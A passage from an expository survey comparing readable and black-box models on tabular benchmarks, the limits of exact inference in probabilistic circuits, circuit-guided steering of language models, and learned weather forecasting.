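Noise also narrows the differences in accuracy between models, and more data does not remove this effect. Suppose 5% of borrowers belong to a group in which 55% default. A model that predicts repayment for the whole group is wrong about 55% of it, while one that predicts default is wrong about 45%, so their overall error rates differ by only half a percentage point. If everyone in the group defaulted, the difference would be five points. When outcomes are close to 50/50, models can disagree about many people and still have almost the same accuracy.

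Rudin suggests that a large set of good models probably contains a simple one, because if the good models differ widely from one another, some are likely to be close to simpler functions. If that is right, and somebody can find the simple model, choosing it sacrifices little or no accuracy.

A large Rashomon set may not contain a simple model. A set can contain a million good models that all depend on the same three-way combination of inputs, and then none of them is additive. Semenova and colleagues prove that simpler models exist, but their proof relies on assumptions from approximation theory about how closely one class of functions can approximate another. In a basic version of the argument, suppose a simple model's outputs always stay within δ of the best complex model's, and changing an output by δ changes the loss by at most Kδ. Then the simple model's loss is at most Kδ above the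 best, so it lies in the Rashomon set whenever θ is at least Kδ. With the Brier score, K is 2, so a simple model that always stays within 0.01 of the best model's probabilities scores at most 0.02 worse.

The mathematics is sound, but it assumes that a simple model can come that close, which is most of what a sceptic would want proved. Whether this assumption holds depends on the dataset, and noise doesn't guarantee it.

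Semenova and colleagues suggest that if several standard methods perform about equally well on a dataset, the Rashomon set may be large, and the harder search for a readable model is more likely to succeed. They also tried classes of increasing size, such as deeper and deeper trees, on 52 datasets. Every time, the best training error fell at first while the Rashomon ratio stayed about the same or grew, and then the error levelled off while the ratio dropped. The turning point was often a good place to stop adding complexity.

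Rudin's main example for tables is a 2018 competition in which FICO released credit data and asked entrants to build a black box that predicts default and then explain it. By Rudin's account, the readable models did as well as the black boxes. Rudin and colleagues entered an additive model and won one of the prizes, although the organisers had not asked for a readable model. Even a single sparse tree classifies about 72% of these applicants correctly, matching the black boxes.

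### Breiman's view and the dispute over the trade-off

In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), Breiman drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same effect, arguing that accuracy generally requires more complex methods than simple, readable functions. He gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Random forests, which average the votes of many trees, got an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction.

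Breiman also saw the existence of many good models as a reason to distrust interpretations of any one of them. If ten equally accurate models imply ten different accounts of which inputs matter, someone who reads only one learns about that model but not necessarily about the world. Rudin sees an advantage in having many good models, since experts can choose the one that makes the most sense to them. These positions are compatible if the aim is only to check what a model does before using it, but they conflict when someone treats the model's plots as a discovery about credit or disease.

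The disagreement over the "trade-off" is partly about what the word means. In one sense a trade-off is unavoidable, because readable models are a subset of all models, and the best member of a subset cannot beat the best member of the whole. Rudin can accept this and still claim that the loss in accuracy is often zero or too small to matter, and that people assume a large loss without checking. Rudin's example is a well-known chart from DARPA, the American military research agency, that shows accuracy falling as explainability rises but plots no data.

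Rudin also objects to comparing models on a fixed dataset. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on the original data. By reading the results, the team found errors in the data and false assumptions about where it came from. Fixing those improved accuracy much more than changing the algorithm would have. On this view, a readable model can raise accuracy over the course of a project. That seems plausible for messy data, but a team can also use a readable model to clean its data and then fit a black box to the cleaned data.

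People also disagree about how much a loss of accuracy should matter. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has long relied on treatments whose workings nobody understood, such as aspirin, because trials showed that they were effective. On that view, careful testing can justify a black box, and giving up accuracy for readability may harm patients. Rudin would reply that testing misses faults that someone reading the model would catch, and reports never having met a high-stakes problem that needed a black box. Rudin proposes that anyone who sells one should at least have to publish how accurate readable methods are on the same task. The importance of this disagreement depends on how much accuracy is lost, which people can measure.

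### TabArena

The most careful public comparison is *TabArena*, for which Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks by hand and kept 51. They dropped duplicates, artificial data, tables made from images, and datasets where a random split into training and test rows would make no sense. Each remaining dataset comes from a real prediction task and has 500 to 250,000 training rows.

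They ran most models with their default settings and with 200 random alternatives, then scored the best setting and a weighted average of the predictions from several settings, called an ensemble. They measured error by root mean squared error for numerical targets, log loss for tasks with more than two classes, and a measure based on AUC for yes/no questions. AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen "yes" case a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

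The ranking uses Elo scores, a system from chess. If one model is d points ahead of another, its expected win rate is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). A lead of 100 points gives an expected win rate of 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. The benchmark sets the score of a random forest with default settings to 1,000. The table's win rates against the explainable boosting machine are calculated with this formula from the scores of the tuned and ensembled versions of both models.

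| Model | Elo, default | Elo, tuned and ensembled | Expected wins against the explainable boosting machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1246 | 1569 | 83% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1206 | 1532 | 80% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1432 | 1489 | 76% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1229 | 1446 | 71% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1202 | 1292 | |
| Random forest | 1000 | 1201 | 37% |
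| Linear or logistic regression | 856 | 919 | 10% |

The explainable boosting machine scores clearly below the best boosted trees and networks, and above linear models by an even wider margin. Much of its deficit against the best models appears only after tuning. With default settings, it matches LightGBM but is well behind CatBoost. Tuning and ensembling add 326 points to LightGBM's score but only 90 to the explainable boosting machine's, perhaps because the additive form leaves less to adjust.

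Elo doesn't measure the size of the errors. Erickson and colleagues report that the best model on each dataset has, on average, an error 14.4% lower than the explainable boosting machine's, 8.3% lower than LightGBM's and 30.6% lower than a linear model's. If the best model's error is 100, the other three are about 117, 109 and 144. So LightGBM's 80% win rate corresponds to an error roughly 7% higher for the explainable boosting machine. A linear model's error is about 32% higher than LightGBM's.

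Pretrained networks have since taken a clear lead over all other models. In Prior Labs' TabArena results from September 2026, TabPFN-3.5 has an Elo score of 1866 and tuned and ensembled LightGBM has 1404, which gives TabPFN-3.5 an expected win rate of 93% against LightGBM. Switching to the best model for each dataset would reduce error by an average of 7.0% from TabPFN-3.5 and 16.4% from LightGBM, so LightGBM's error is about 11% higher than TabPFN-3.5's.

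LightGBM's figure was 8.3% in 2025. It has roughly doubled because the best models improved, so staying with an older method, including a readable one, now means giving up more accuracy. Prior Labs' tables leave out explainable boosting machines and linear models, and Elo scores from the two leaderboards can't be subtracted from each other, since LightGBM has 1532 on one and 1404 on the other. Relative errors are a little safer to combine. If an explainable boosting machine still has about 7% more error than LightGBM, it has around 19% more than TabPFN-3.5. This estimate is rough because it multiplies averages.

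The pretrained model TabPFN-3.5 has an expected win rate against LightGBM of 92% on the 36 smaller TabArena datasets and 98% on the 15 larger ones, which have 10,000 to 100,000 training rows. One might expect pretraining to help mainly on small tables instead, because their data leave more to prior assumptions.

### Where the loss is large and where it vanishes

Few datasets have results close to the 7% or 19% average, so the next table shows nine of the 51 datasets from Erickson and colleagues' 2025 results. The linear model, explainable boosting machine and LightGBM are tuned and ensembled. The last column gives the best score that any neural network reached in any configuration. This slightly overstates the networks' performance, because the best score is chosen after the results are known.

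| Prediction task | Measure | Linear | Explainable boosting machine | LightGBM | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit | AUC | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| Serious credit trouble | AUC | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 | 0.867 |
| Diabetes | AUC | 0.831 | 0.840 | 0.837 | 0.844 |
| Accepting a coupon while driving | AUC | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.845 | 0.852 |
| Airline passenger satisfaction | AUC | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
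| Medical insurance costs | error | 6,085 | 4,499 | 4,512 | 4,508 |
| Diamond prices | error | 1,144 | 612 | 519 | 510 |
| Noise from an aircraft wing section | error | 4.74 | 1.94 | 1.45 | 1.07 |
| Protein structure | error | 5.14 | 4.23 | 3.38 | 2.91 |

The home-equity data appear to be the FICO competition data, and they support Rudin's account of that competition. The explainable boosting machine correctly ranks a random pair of one good and one bad borrower 79.9% of the time, and the best network does so 80.1% of the time. Logistic regression is only 1.5 points behind. The readable additive model is also level or nearly level on the other credit dataset, on diabetes and on insurance costs.

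Most of these tasks involve predicting what will happen to a person, and the columns leave much of the outcome unexplained. Diamond prices and wing noise are much more predictable, and on those tasks the additive model is much less accurate than its competitors. The wing data have only about 1,500 rows and a handful of inputs, so neither size nor the number of columns explains the gap. Physical quantities often depend on products of three or four variables, which an additive model with pairwise terms cannot represent. These results fit the Rashomon argument, which implies that simple models lose little accuracy when outcomes are noisy but does not imply this when outcomes are predictable.

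On the coupon data, LightGBM, XGBoost, CatBoost and two of the networks all score between 0.843 and 0.852. Semenova and colleagues treat such similar scores from different methods as a practical sign that the Rashomon set is large and that a simple model is likely to do as well. Yet the explainable boosting machine scores only 0.807, so a near-tie among complex models evidently doesn't show that an additive model can match them. Another readable form might do better. Short sets of rules are a good candidate, since the data come from a 2017 paper, with Rudin among its authors, that introduced a method for learning them.

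### How a model can lose most comparisons by very little

An Elo score depends only on which model wins each comparison. LightGBM's leads of 0.002 on serious credit trouble and 0.85 on protein structure both count as wins.

A small but steady disadvantage is therefore enough to give a model a poor rank. Suppose a model's true AUC is 0.002 lower than its rival's on every dataset, and chance moves each measured difference by about 0.002 either way. The model then loses 84% of comparisons, which is an Elo gap of about 290 points. That is more than the 240 points between LightGBM and the explainable boosting machine, even though the model misorders only two more pairs in every thousand than its rival. The real gap comes from both near-ties, as on the credit data, and heavy losses, as on the protein data, and the Elo score alone does not show how much each contributes.

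Percentage reductions in error can mislead in the other direction, by making small differences look large. If one model has an AUC of 0.998 and another 0.999, the second has half the error, but hardly anyone would notice the difference in use. Prior Labs found that two nearly solved datasets account for most of the gap in average error between TabPFN-3.5 and a rival network.

Whether a small loss of accuracy matters depends on how often someone uses the model and how serious its mistakes are. Losing half a percentage point means five more wrong decisions in every thousand. A clinic that sees a few hundred patients a year could reasonably accept that in exchange for a model it can check, but a lender with a million applications would make 5,000 more wrong decisions.

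TabArena also does not test Rudin's point about the whole project, because nobody in the benchmark read a curve, noticed a problem with a column and went back to fix it. Erickson and colleagues used each dataset as they found it and added no new columns. They note that adding columns could change the ranking.

### Readable methods against one another

Billa and colleagues compared readable methods to see which to choose, using 137 datasets with numerical targets and 79 with yes/no targets. They included no black-box models, so the study cannot measure how much less accurate, if at all, readable models are.

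For numerical targets, explainable boosting machines rank first, followed by symbolic regression (which searches for a short formula that fits the data), an additive model built from small neural networks, and a linear model that includes squares and products of the inputs. Plain linear models, single trees and nearest-neighbour prediction rank lowest. Billa and colleagues found no statistically significant gap between explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression when they compared the scores themselves and not just the ranks. This is a strong result for symbolic regression, whose output can be a single line of algebra. It did especially well on small datasets and worse on larger ones, apparently because its preference for short formulas was too strict for it to benefit from the extra data.

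For yes/no targets, explainable boosting machines are slightly ahead and naive Bayes is clearly behind, but the methods in between overlap too much to rank reliably. Billa and colleagues tried to use a dataset's properties, such as its size and how much the classes overlap, to predict which method would perform best. This worked fairly well for numerical targets but failed for yes/no ones, so a person with a yes/no problem has to compare several methods on their own data.

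The contrast resembles the one in TabArena, where the additive model's largest losses are mostly on numerical targets. This may be partly because accuracy on yes/no questions ignores how confident the model was, while a price model's measured error grows with every dollar by which it misses. That can't be the full explanation, since Billa and colleagues found the same lack of order with the Brier score, which does take confidence into account.

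Kruschel and colleagues (2025) compared additive models with black boxes on a narrower selection of datasets. Billa and colleagues describe the result as strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. This is compatible with TabArena if it means that a readable model need not be less accurate on any given table, since TabArena has plenty of tables where it isn't. But there is a trade-off in average accuracy over many tables when every model is tuned as well as possible.

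### New hospitals, later years and very large tables

All the TabArena results assume that new cases resemble the old ones. In practice, a hospital may buy a model trained on other hospitals' data, or a bank may use last year's loans to judge this year's applicants. A second benchmark, BeyondArena, includes such cases. In its grouped datasets, the test rows come from a group absent from the training data, such as a new country or hospital. In its temporal datasets, they come from a later period. It also has tables with up to a million rows, and others with text or columns that take very many different values.

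Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5 ranks first on BeyondArena overall, but that conventional networks (plain multilayer networks tuned and refitted for each table) still lead on the grouped, temporal and large datasets. Many of the temporal tables are also large. On tables with at most 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matches the best conventional models on grouped and temporal data, so size may be its main remaining weakness.

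Prior Labs' published comparison includes no readable models. The nearest evidence comes from Billa and colleagues, who tested an artificial version of the problem. For numerical targets, they removed a quarter of the range from the training data, for example all the most expensive houses, and tested the models on that quarter. For yes/no targets, they changed the share of "yes" cases by up to a factor of two. Explainable boosting machines, symbolic regression and the neural additive model still ranked highest for numerical targets. Single trees and the linear model with squares and products of its inputs dropped in the ranking, while a linear model that shrinks its weights towards zero did comparatively well.

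## What exact inference costs in expressive power

The models for tables predict a single chosen target, whereas a Bayesian network can in principle answer questions about any of its variables. But for some large Bayesian networks, the arithmetic used in the sprinkler example would take too long to be practical. Probabilistic circuits avoid this problem by restricting the model's form so that such answers are always exact, and fast to compute relative to the circuit's size. The restriction also makes complicated data harder to represent, and language is a good test of how much harder.

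### Variable elimination

The obvious way to find the chance of a slippery pavement is to list all 32 combinations of the five variables and add up the probabilities of the 16 in which the pavement is slippery. Variable elimination gets the same answer from smaller tables, by summing out the variables in turn:

1. Season. Average over summer and winter to get the probability of each combination of sprinkler and rain. These are the 0.055, 0.295, 0.245 and 0.405 from the earlier calculation. No later step needs the season.
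2. Sprinkler and rain. Multiply each of the four numbers by the chance of a wet pavement in that case, and add the results. This gives 0.540.
3. Wetness. The chance of a slippery pavement is 0.540 × 0.7 + 0.460 × 0.05, or 0.401.

No step needs a table over more than three variables, which has 8 entries.

The order of elimination can greatly affect the size of the tables. In a network where one disease has arrows to 30 symptoms, summing out the symptoms first needs only tables of four numbers, but summing out the disease first creates a single table over all 30 symptoms, with 2³⁰ entries, more than a billion.

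Some networks have no good elimination order. For example, a forest might be divided into a 50 by 50 grid of plots, each healthy or diseased and dependent on the plots to its north and west. The model needs at most four numbers per plot, or 10,000 in total. But eliminating the plots column by column produces a table over about 50 plots, with around 2⁵⁰ entries (a million billion), and no other order does much better. Peharz notes that the computation needed for exact inference grows exponentially with a network's tree-width, which is roughly the number of variables in the largest table under the best order.

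A better algorithm is unlikely to make exact inference fast for every Bayesian network, because these networks can encode logic puzzles. For a puzzle with 100 true-or-false unknowns, the network has a coin flip for each unknown, a node for each condition, and a final node that is "yes" only if every condition holds. The probability of "yes" is above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast exact method for all Bayesian networks would also solve all such puzzles quickly. Problems at least as hard as these puzzles are called NP-hard, and most computer scientists believe that no fast general method for them exists.

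One response is to accept approximate answers, for example from a network trained to produce them (amortised inference). The other is to allow only models in which the large tables never arise.

### Probabilistic circuits

A probabilistic circuit calculates a probability by passing numbers up from its inputs to a single output. It has three kinds of node:

- An input node gives the probability of one variable's value, such as 0.1 for rain and 0.9 for no rain.
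- A product node multiplies the numbers from the nodes below it, called its children.
- A sum node takes a weighted average of its children. The weights are fixed and add up to 1.

*Geometry-Aware Probabilistic Circuits via Voronoi Tessellations* (Sidheekh and Natarajan, 2026) sets out the two rules that make exact inference fast. The children of a product node must share no variables (decomposability), and the children of a sum node must all cover the same variables (smoothness).

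Season, sprinkler and rain from the earlier example fit into a small circuit with one sum node and two product nodes:

0.5 × [summer] × [sprinkler: 0.6] × [rain: 0.1] + 0.5 × [winter] × [sprinkler: 0.1] × [rain: 0.5]

The input node [summer] is 1 in summer and 0 in winter, and [winter] is the reverse. When a value is missing, every input node for that variable outputs 1. The rest of the calculation stays the same.

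| Known values | Summer product | Winter product | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer, sprinkler on, rain | 1 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 0 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0 | 0.03 |
| Sprinkler on, rain | 1 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.055 |
| Sprinkler on | 1 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 1 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.35 |

We can also use the last two rows to compute a conditional probability. If the sprinkler is on and nobody recorded the season, the chance of rain is 0.055 / 0.35, or about 0.16.

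Outputting 1 for a missing value works because of the decomposability rule. If the rain reading is missing, the summer product should be the total over both possibilities, 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9. The sprinkler's 0.6 doesn't depend on rain, so it factors out, giving 0.6 × (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.6 × 1. If a product node broke the rule by multiplying two nodes that both depend on rain, one with values 0.1 and 0.9 and the other with 0.5 and 0.5, the correct total would be 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.5, but replacing both nodes with 1 would give 1. At a sum node, the weights are constants, so the total can be computed for each child separately and then weighted. One pass through the circuit therefore gives the probability of any set of known values, in time proportional to the number of connections.

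A network that makes exact inference difficult generally needs a large circuit to represent it. In the example, wetness depends on sprinkler and rain together, so adding it takes a separate branch for each of their four combinations. Translating the forest directly into a circuit would take an astronomical number of branches. Inference in a circuit always takes time proportional to the circuit's size, but a small circuit may be unable to represent the data.

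### N-grams and hidden Markov models

A language model gives a probability for each possible next token, where a token is a word or part of a word. The oldest kind still in use is the n-gram model, a table of counts. A trigram model estimates the chance of the next token from how often it followed the previous two in the training text. GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which form about 2.5 billion possible pairs. Most of these pairs never occur in any training text. Looking back ten tokens would take a table with about 10⁴⁷ rows. N-gram models were nevertheless the standard for speech recognition and machine translation for decades.

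Formally, a modern language model is similar to an n-gram model. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model with a window of L tokens generates text as a Markov chain of order L, meaning that each new token depends only on the last L. An n-gram model is also such a chain, with a much smaller L. The modern model calculates its probabilities from learned weights instead of looking them up, so it can handle contexts that never appeared in its training text.

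A hidden Markov model summarises the past in a hidden state, like the weather in the ice-cream example. For language, it might have a thousand states, each with fixed probabilities for the next token and the next state. It is a probabilistic circuit, so it can handle a missing word as easily as a missing value for rain. A standard language model has to fill a gap in the middle of a sentence by trying candidates and computing how probable the rest of the sentence is after each one, and a three-token gap has about 10¹⁴ candidates.

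However, the earlier text can affect predictions of the later text only through the hidden state. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that the information shared between the two is at most the logarithm of the number of states. With 1,024 states, that is 10 bits, about enough to record which of a thousand words came last. In the paper's example, a sentence begins "they fired the coach after just one". A standard hidden Markov model predicts almost the same next words when "employee" replaces "coach", although "season" and "game" should become much less likely.

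Doubling the number of states adds only one bit of memory. *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices* describes a compressed form of the weights that allows far more states, and reports the best results among a variety of tractable models on two language benchmarks. But Yidou-Weng and colleagues found that a compressed model with 16,384 states was not significantly better than an ordinary one with 1,024, which takes a similar amount of computation.

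### The output bottleneck

Transformers, the networks behind most large language models, predict text much better than circuits do. *The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) investigates why. It describes both kinds of model as an encoder that turns the preceding tokens into a short list of d numbers, followed by an output layer that turns those numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

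In a hidden Markov model, the d numbers are the probabilities of the hidden states. The prediction is the average of the states' fixed distributions, weighted by those probabilities. An average can't exceed its largest component, so for the model to give "York" a probability of 99% after "New", at least one state must give "York" at least 99%. That state has at most 1% left for all other tokens. A model with 128 states can therefore give a probability of 99% to at most 128 different tokens, out of more than 50,000. In language, the next token is often nearly certain, as in the last letters of a long word or the second half of a set phrase.

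A transformer's output layer has no such limit. It multiplies the d numbers by a matrix to get a score, called a logit, for each token. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. In principle, d = 2 would be enough to make any token nearly certain. If the tokens are spaced around a circle and the two numbers are drawn as an arrow from the centre, pointing the arrow at a token gives that token the highest score, and a long enough arrow gives it almost all the probability.

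To measure how much this matters, Zhao and colleagues swapped the output layers, which gave them four models. The parameter counts below are for d = 128, their largest setting.

| Model | Encoder | Output | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov model | Hidden state | Mixture of fixed distributions | 6.45 million |
| Logit variant | Hidden state | Scores and softmax | 12.93 million |
| Probability-space transformer | Attention | Mixture of fixed distributions | 13.27 million |
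| Transformer | Attention | Scores and softmax | 13.27 million |

They trained the models on 17,736 sequences of 64 tokens from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, and on 200,000 sequences of 128 tokens from WikiText-103, which consists of Wikipedia articles. They plot the validation losses without printing the values, but they describe a consistent order. With the same encoder, models that used scores and softmax always did better than models that used a mixture. On the Penn Treebank, the logit variant of the hidden Markov model performed about as well as the transformer. On WikiText-103, it did much better than the plain hidden Markov model and better than the probability-space transformer, but clearly worse than the ordinary transformer.

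Changing the output layer alone therefore closed nearly all of the gap on the small dataset and part of it on the larger one. Some of the improvement may come from size, because the logit variant has twice as many parameters as the plain hidden Markov model. However, the two transformers differ in the same direction even though they are the same size. The transformer is tiny, with two layers, so matching it is far from matching a current language model.

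The improvement also removes the model's exact inference. In the logit variant, the prediction is no longer a weighted average with fixed components, so setting a missing token's input to 1 doesn't give the right answer. The program would have to follow every possible token separately, as with a transformer. Zhao and colleagues' experiment shows how much accuracy the mixture rule loses, but not how to recover it while keeping inference exact.

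### Fixed and flexible routing

The remaining gap on WikiText-103 suggests that the encoder matters too. A transformer's encoder uses attention, which calculates at each position how much weight to give each earlier token, based on what the tokens are. For the word "it", the largest weight may go to a noun three words back in one sentence and twenty words back in another.

A circuit combines different variables only at its product nodes, whose layout is chosen before training. Most practical circuits follow a single binary tree. The tree might join token 1 to token 2 and token 3 to token 4, then join those pairs, and so on until it covers the whole text. Tokens that the tree joins late can influence each other only through the few numbers that pass between its large branches.

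Zhao and colleagues tested this on sequences of random tokens that contain copies. In the adjacent data, each token appears twice in a row, as in A A B B. In the distant data, the second half repeats the first, as in A B A B. They built one circuit whose tree first joins neighbours and another whose tree first joins each token to its distant copy. The table gives the average log loss per token.

| Data | Circuit that joins neighbours | Circuit that joins distant copies | Transformer |
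|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent copies | 3.158 | 6.283 | 3.018 |
| Distant copies | 6.297 | 3.144 | 3.018 |

A circuit's loss was close to the transformer's with the right tree but doubled with the wrong one. Half of the tokens in the adjacent data are random, so we would expect about double the loss from a model that missed the copying altogether. The same transformer design handled both patterns without anyone choosing a layout for it.

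Their theory supports the same conclusion. They use separation rank to measure how strongly a function ties two groups of variables together. This is the smallest number of terms of the form g(first group) × h(second group) that add up to the function. Independent groups need one term, while an exact copy of a token from a vocabulary of 500 needs 500. They argue that a circuit can reach ranks comparable to a transformer's, but only for groupings that fit its tree. Their proof gives an upper bound on the rank, so the experiment is better evidence that circuits reach such ranks.

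One possible remedy is to join circuits with different trees under a single sum node, which keeps marginals exact. Zhao and colleagues prove that such a combination can compactly represent some functions that no compact circuit with one tree can. Combining trees helped less as the data became more realistic. On a mixture of the two copying tasks, the loss fell from 6.219 for the best single tree to 5.431 for a combination of circuits trained separately. On short air-travel queries, the loss fell from 6.975 to 6.755 at best, and on the Penn Treebank it stayed at 6.527.

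The evidence that fixed routing hurts performance on real text is weaker than the copying results suggest. Zhao and colleagues also trained transformers whose attention had to follow a fixed tree. On the Penn Treebank, these had losses of 3.827 and 3.871, compared with 3.818 for the unrestricted transformer. The first gap is about the size of the variation between runs. Either long-range routing matters little on short stretches of text, or a transformer can work around a fixed tree more easily than a circuit can.

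Sidheekh and Natarajan tried making a circuit route by content. They assigned each data point to its nearest centre, which determined the branch of a sum node that applied. The boundaries between the resulting regions are usually slanted, so whether a point belongs to a region depends on several variables together. A total over one variable then no longer factors out at the product nodes, and exact inference fails even if the rest of the circuit is simple. One of their two fixes surrounds each region with boxes and computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the answer. The other allows only regions that factor over the same groups of variables as the product nodes, which restores exact answers but limits how the circuit can route points.

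### Hard limits on approximation

A better training method or a different tractable model might still narrow the gap, but no such improvement can work for every distribution unless NP-hard problems turn out to be easy. Leland and Choi (2025) prove this in *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Probabilistic Circuits* for any model that can compute marginals quickly. They show that building such a model is NP-hard even if it only has to come within some fixed total variation distance, below 1/4, of an arbitrary distribution. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to the same event.

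The proof uses a logic puzzle with an extra yes/no switch. If the switch is on, the other variables must solve the puzzle. If it is off, they must all be "yes", which allows exactly one combination. All permitted combinations are equally likely. If the puzzle has no solution, the switch is never on. If it has m solutions, the switch is on with probability m / (m + 1), which is at least 1/2. A model that is off by less than 1/4 therefore gives the switch a probability below 1/4 in the first case and above 1/4 in the second. Anyone who could quickly build such a model could find out whether the puzzle has a solution by computing one marginal, the probability that the switch is on.

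Nobody has shown that ordinary text is as hard as these puzzles, so the theorem doesn't explain the gap in language. The theorem rules out a general method for turning any distribution into an approximate circuit with a guaranteed bound on the error. Even a small total error may be too large for conditional questions. If an event has a true probability of 0.001 and the model gives it 0.01, the difference is only 0.009, but any probability conditioned on that event could be badly wrong.

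A circuit that must give more kinds of exact answer may have to be much larger. A circuit is deterministic if, for any complete set of values, at most one child of each sum node is above zero. The season circuit is deterministic because it is never both summer and winter. In a deterministic circuit, finding the most probable way to fill in missing values is also fast. Leland and Choi describe distributions over n² yes/no variables for which an ordinary circuit needs a size roughly proportional to n², but a deterministic one needs a size exponential in n, even with an allowed error of nearly 1/16.

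However, circuits may not be the most expressive tractable models possible. *The Limits of Tractable Marginalization* (Broadrick, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) shows that hidden Markov models and the other well-known tractable models are all circuits of one general type. It also constructs simple functions whose marginals are fast to compute but which, under a standard conjecture, have no compact circuit of that type. Nobody has yet used this result to build a better model of language.

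### Circuits that steer language models

A circuit that predicts text poorly can still be useful alongside a model that predicts it well. Suppose someone wants a sentence that contains the word "snow". A language model chooses one token at a time, and calculating the chance that "snow" will appear later would mean adding up every possible continuation. A hidden Markov model can calculate that chance exactly for its own distribution. *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (2023) combined the two by training a hidden Markov model to imitate the language model and then weighting each candidate token:

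new probability ∝ language model's probability × hidden Markov model's chance of meeting the constraint after that token

Suppose the language model assigns probabilities of 0.6 to "cold" and 0.4 to "falling", and the hidden Markov model puts the chance of a later "snow" at 0.1 after "cold" and 0.3 after "falling". The products are 0.06 and 0.12, so after normalizing, "falling" has a probability of two thirds. Masking, a simpler method, removes only tokens that would break a rule immediately, so it can leave a sentence with only awkward ways to satisfy the rule.

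For rules about which words must appear, the program also keeps an exact record of which requirements the text has met. Any token that would make the rule impossible to satisfy gets a probability of zero. Mistakes in the hidden Markov model can therefore make the text clumsy but can't make it break the rule.

Yidou-Weng and colleagues improved the method by using the language model's internal representation of the earlier text to set the probabilities of the hidden states. They could do this because only the part of the model that looks ahead has to be tractable. This lowered the surrogate's perplexity, which is e raised to the log loss, by 10–15% overall and by 60% for the next token. When the task was to write a sentence containing certain words, both this version and the standard hidden Markov model included the words every time, compared with 47.0% and 98.8% of the time for two earlier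 methods. The new version's sentences were also closer to human-written ones, scoring 0.321 against 0.290 on BLEU-4, a measure of shared phrases.

Steering can also target a property that is a matter of degree, such as toxicity. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) gives each token a weight for the property and uses the hidden Markov model to estimate the total effect of the tokens still to come. Yidou-Weng and colleagues used this method to lower the average toxicity score of GPT-2 Large from 0.254 to 0.015. Variety in the text hardly changed, although perplexity rose from 25.6 to 29.8. Generation took 14% longer, while competing methods made it 2 to 40 times slower. The plain hidden Markov model reached 0.016, so the better reading of earlier text made almost no difference here. Weights on single tokens also define toxicity crudely, and a cruel sentence made of ordinary words might get through.

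*Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (2024) extended steering to any rule that a program can check with a fixed number of internal states. A language model with 7 billion parameters, guided by a hidden Markov model with 2 billion, beat GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at inserting text under such rules. A fixed number of states is not enough to check brackets in computer code, because they can nest to any depth. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (Scribner, Vergari and Belle, 2026) reports that four recent open models, one with 1.6 trillion parameters, consistently failed when asked for a short, correctly nested sequence of square and angle brackets.

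The 2024 method handles nesting up to a set depth, but it needs a separate state for every possible stack of open brackets, and the number of stacks grows exponentially with depth. Scribner and colleagues avoid this by calculating probabilities for one bracket at a time and combining them, which works because the way the innermost bracket closes doesn't depend on the brackets outside it. The running time then grows only with the square of the text's length. In tests on hidden Markov models with two states, their answers exactly matched a brute-force count for sequences of up to ten tokens. To use the method on a full language model, they still have to handle tokens that don't match the grammar's symbols, such as a single token that contains both a space and a word.

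## Two scientific tests: weather forecasts and gene perturbations

The structured models in the earlier comparisons assume very little about their subject; an additive model, for example, has the same form for loans as for diamonds. A weather simulator, by contrast, contains the physical laws of motion and heat, so weather forecasting tests how well a network trained on past data can compete with detailed expert knowledge. The genetics test is almost the opposite, because nobody can write down the equations of a cell and the structured models are one-line formulas that contain hardly any biology.

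### How the two kinds of weather model work

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into boxes and stores the temperature, wind, pressure and humidity of each. It uses equations to calculate how these values will change over the next few minutes, updates every box and repeats. Suppose the wind blows from the west at 10 metres per second, and the next box to the west, 9 kilometres away, is 1 °C warmer. In five minutes the air moves 3 kilometres, a third of that distance, so the box warms by about a third of a degree. The model uses approximate formulas for clouds and other processes smaller than a box. At five minutes a step, a ten-day forecast takes 2,880 steps.

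The usual benchmark is HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It divides the atmosphere into boxes about 9 kilometres wide, stacked in 137 layers, according to *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026).

A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network that maps one state of the atmosphere to a later one. GraphCast describes the atmosphere with 227 numbers at each of about a million points on the globe, roughly 236 million in all, and outputs the same numbers for six hours later. It then uses its output as the next input, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. Pangu-Weather has separate networks for jumps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, so it can forecast 31 hours ahead in three steps. Neither model has a built-in rule that wind carries heat,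 so both had to learn such relationships from about four decades of past weather.

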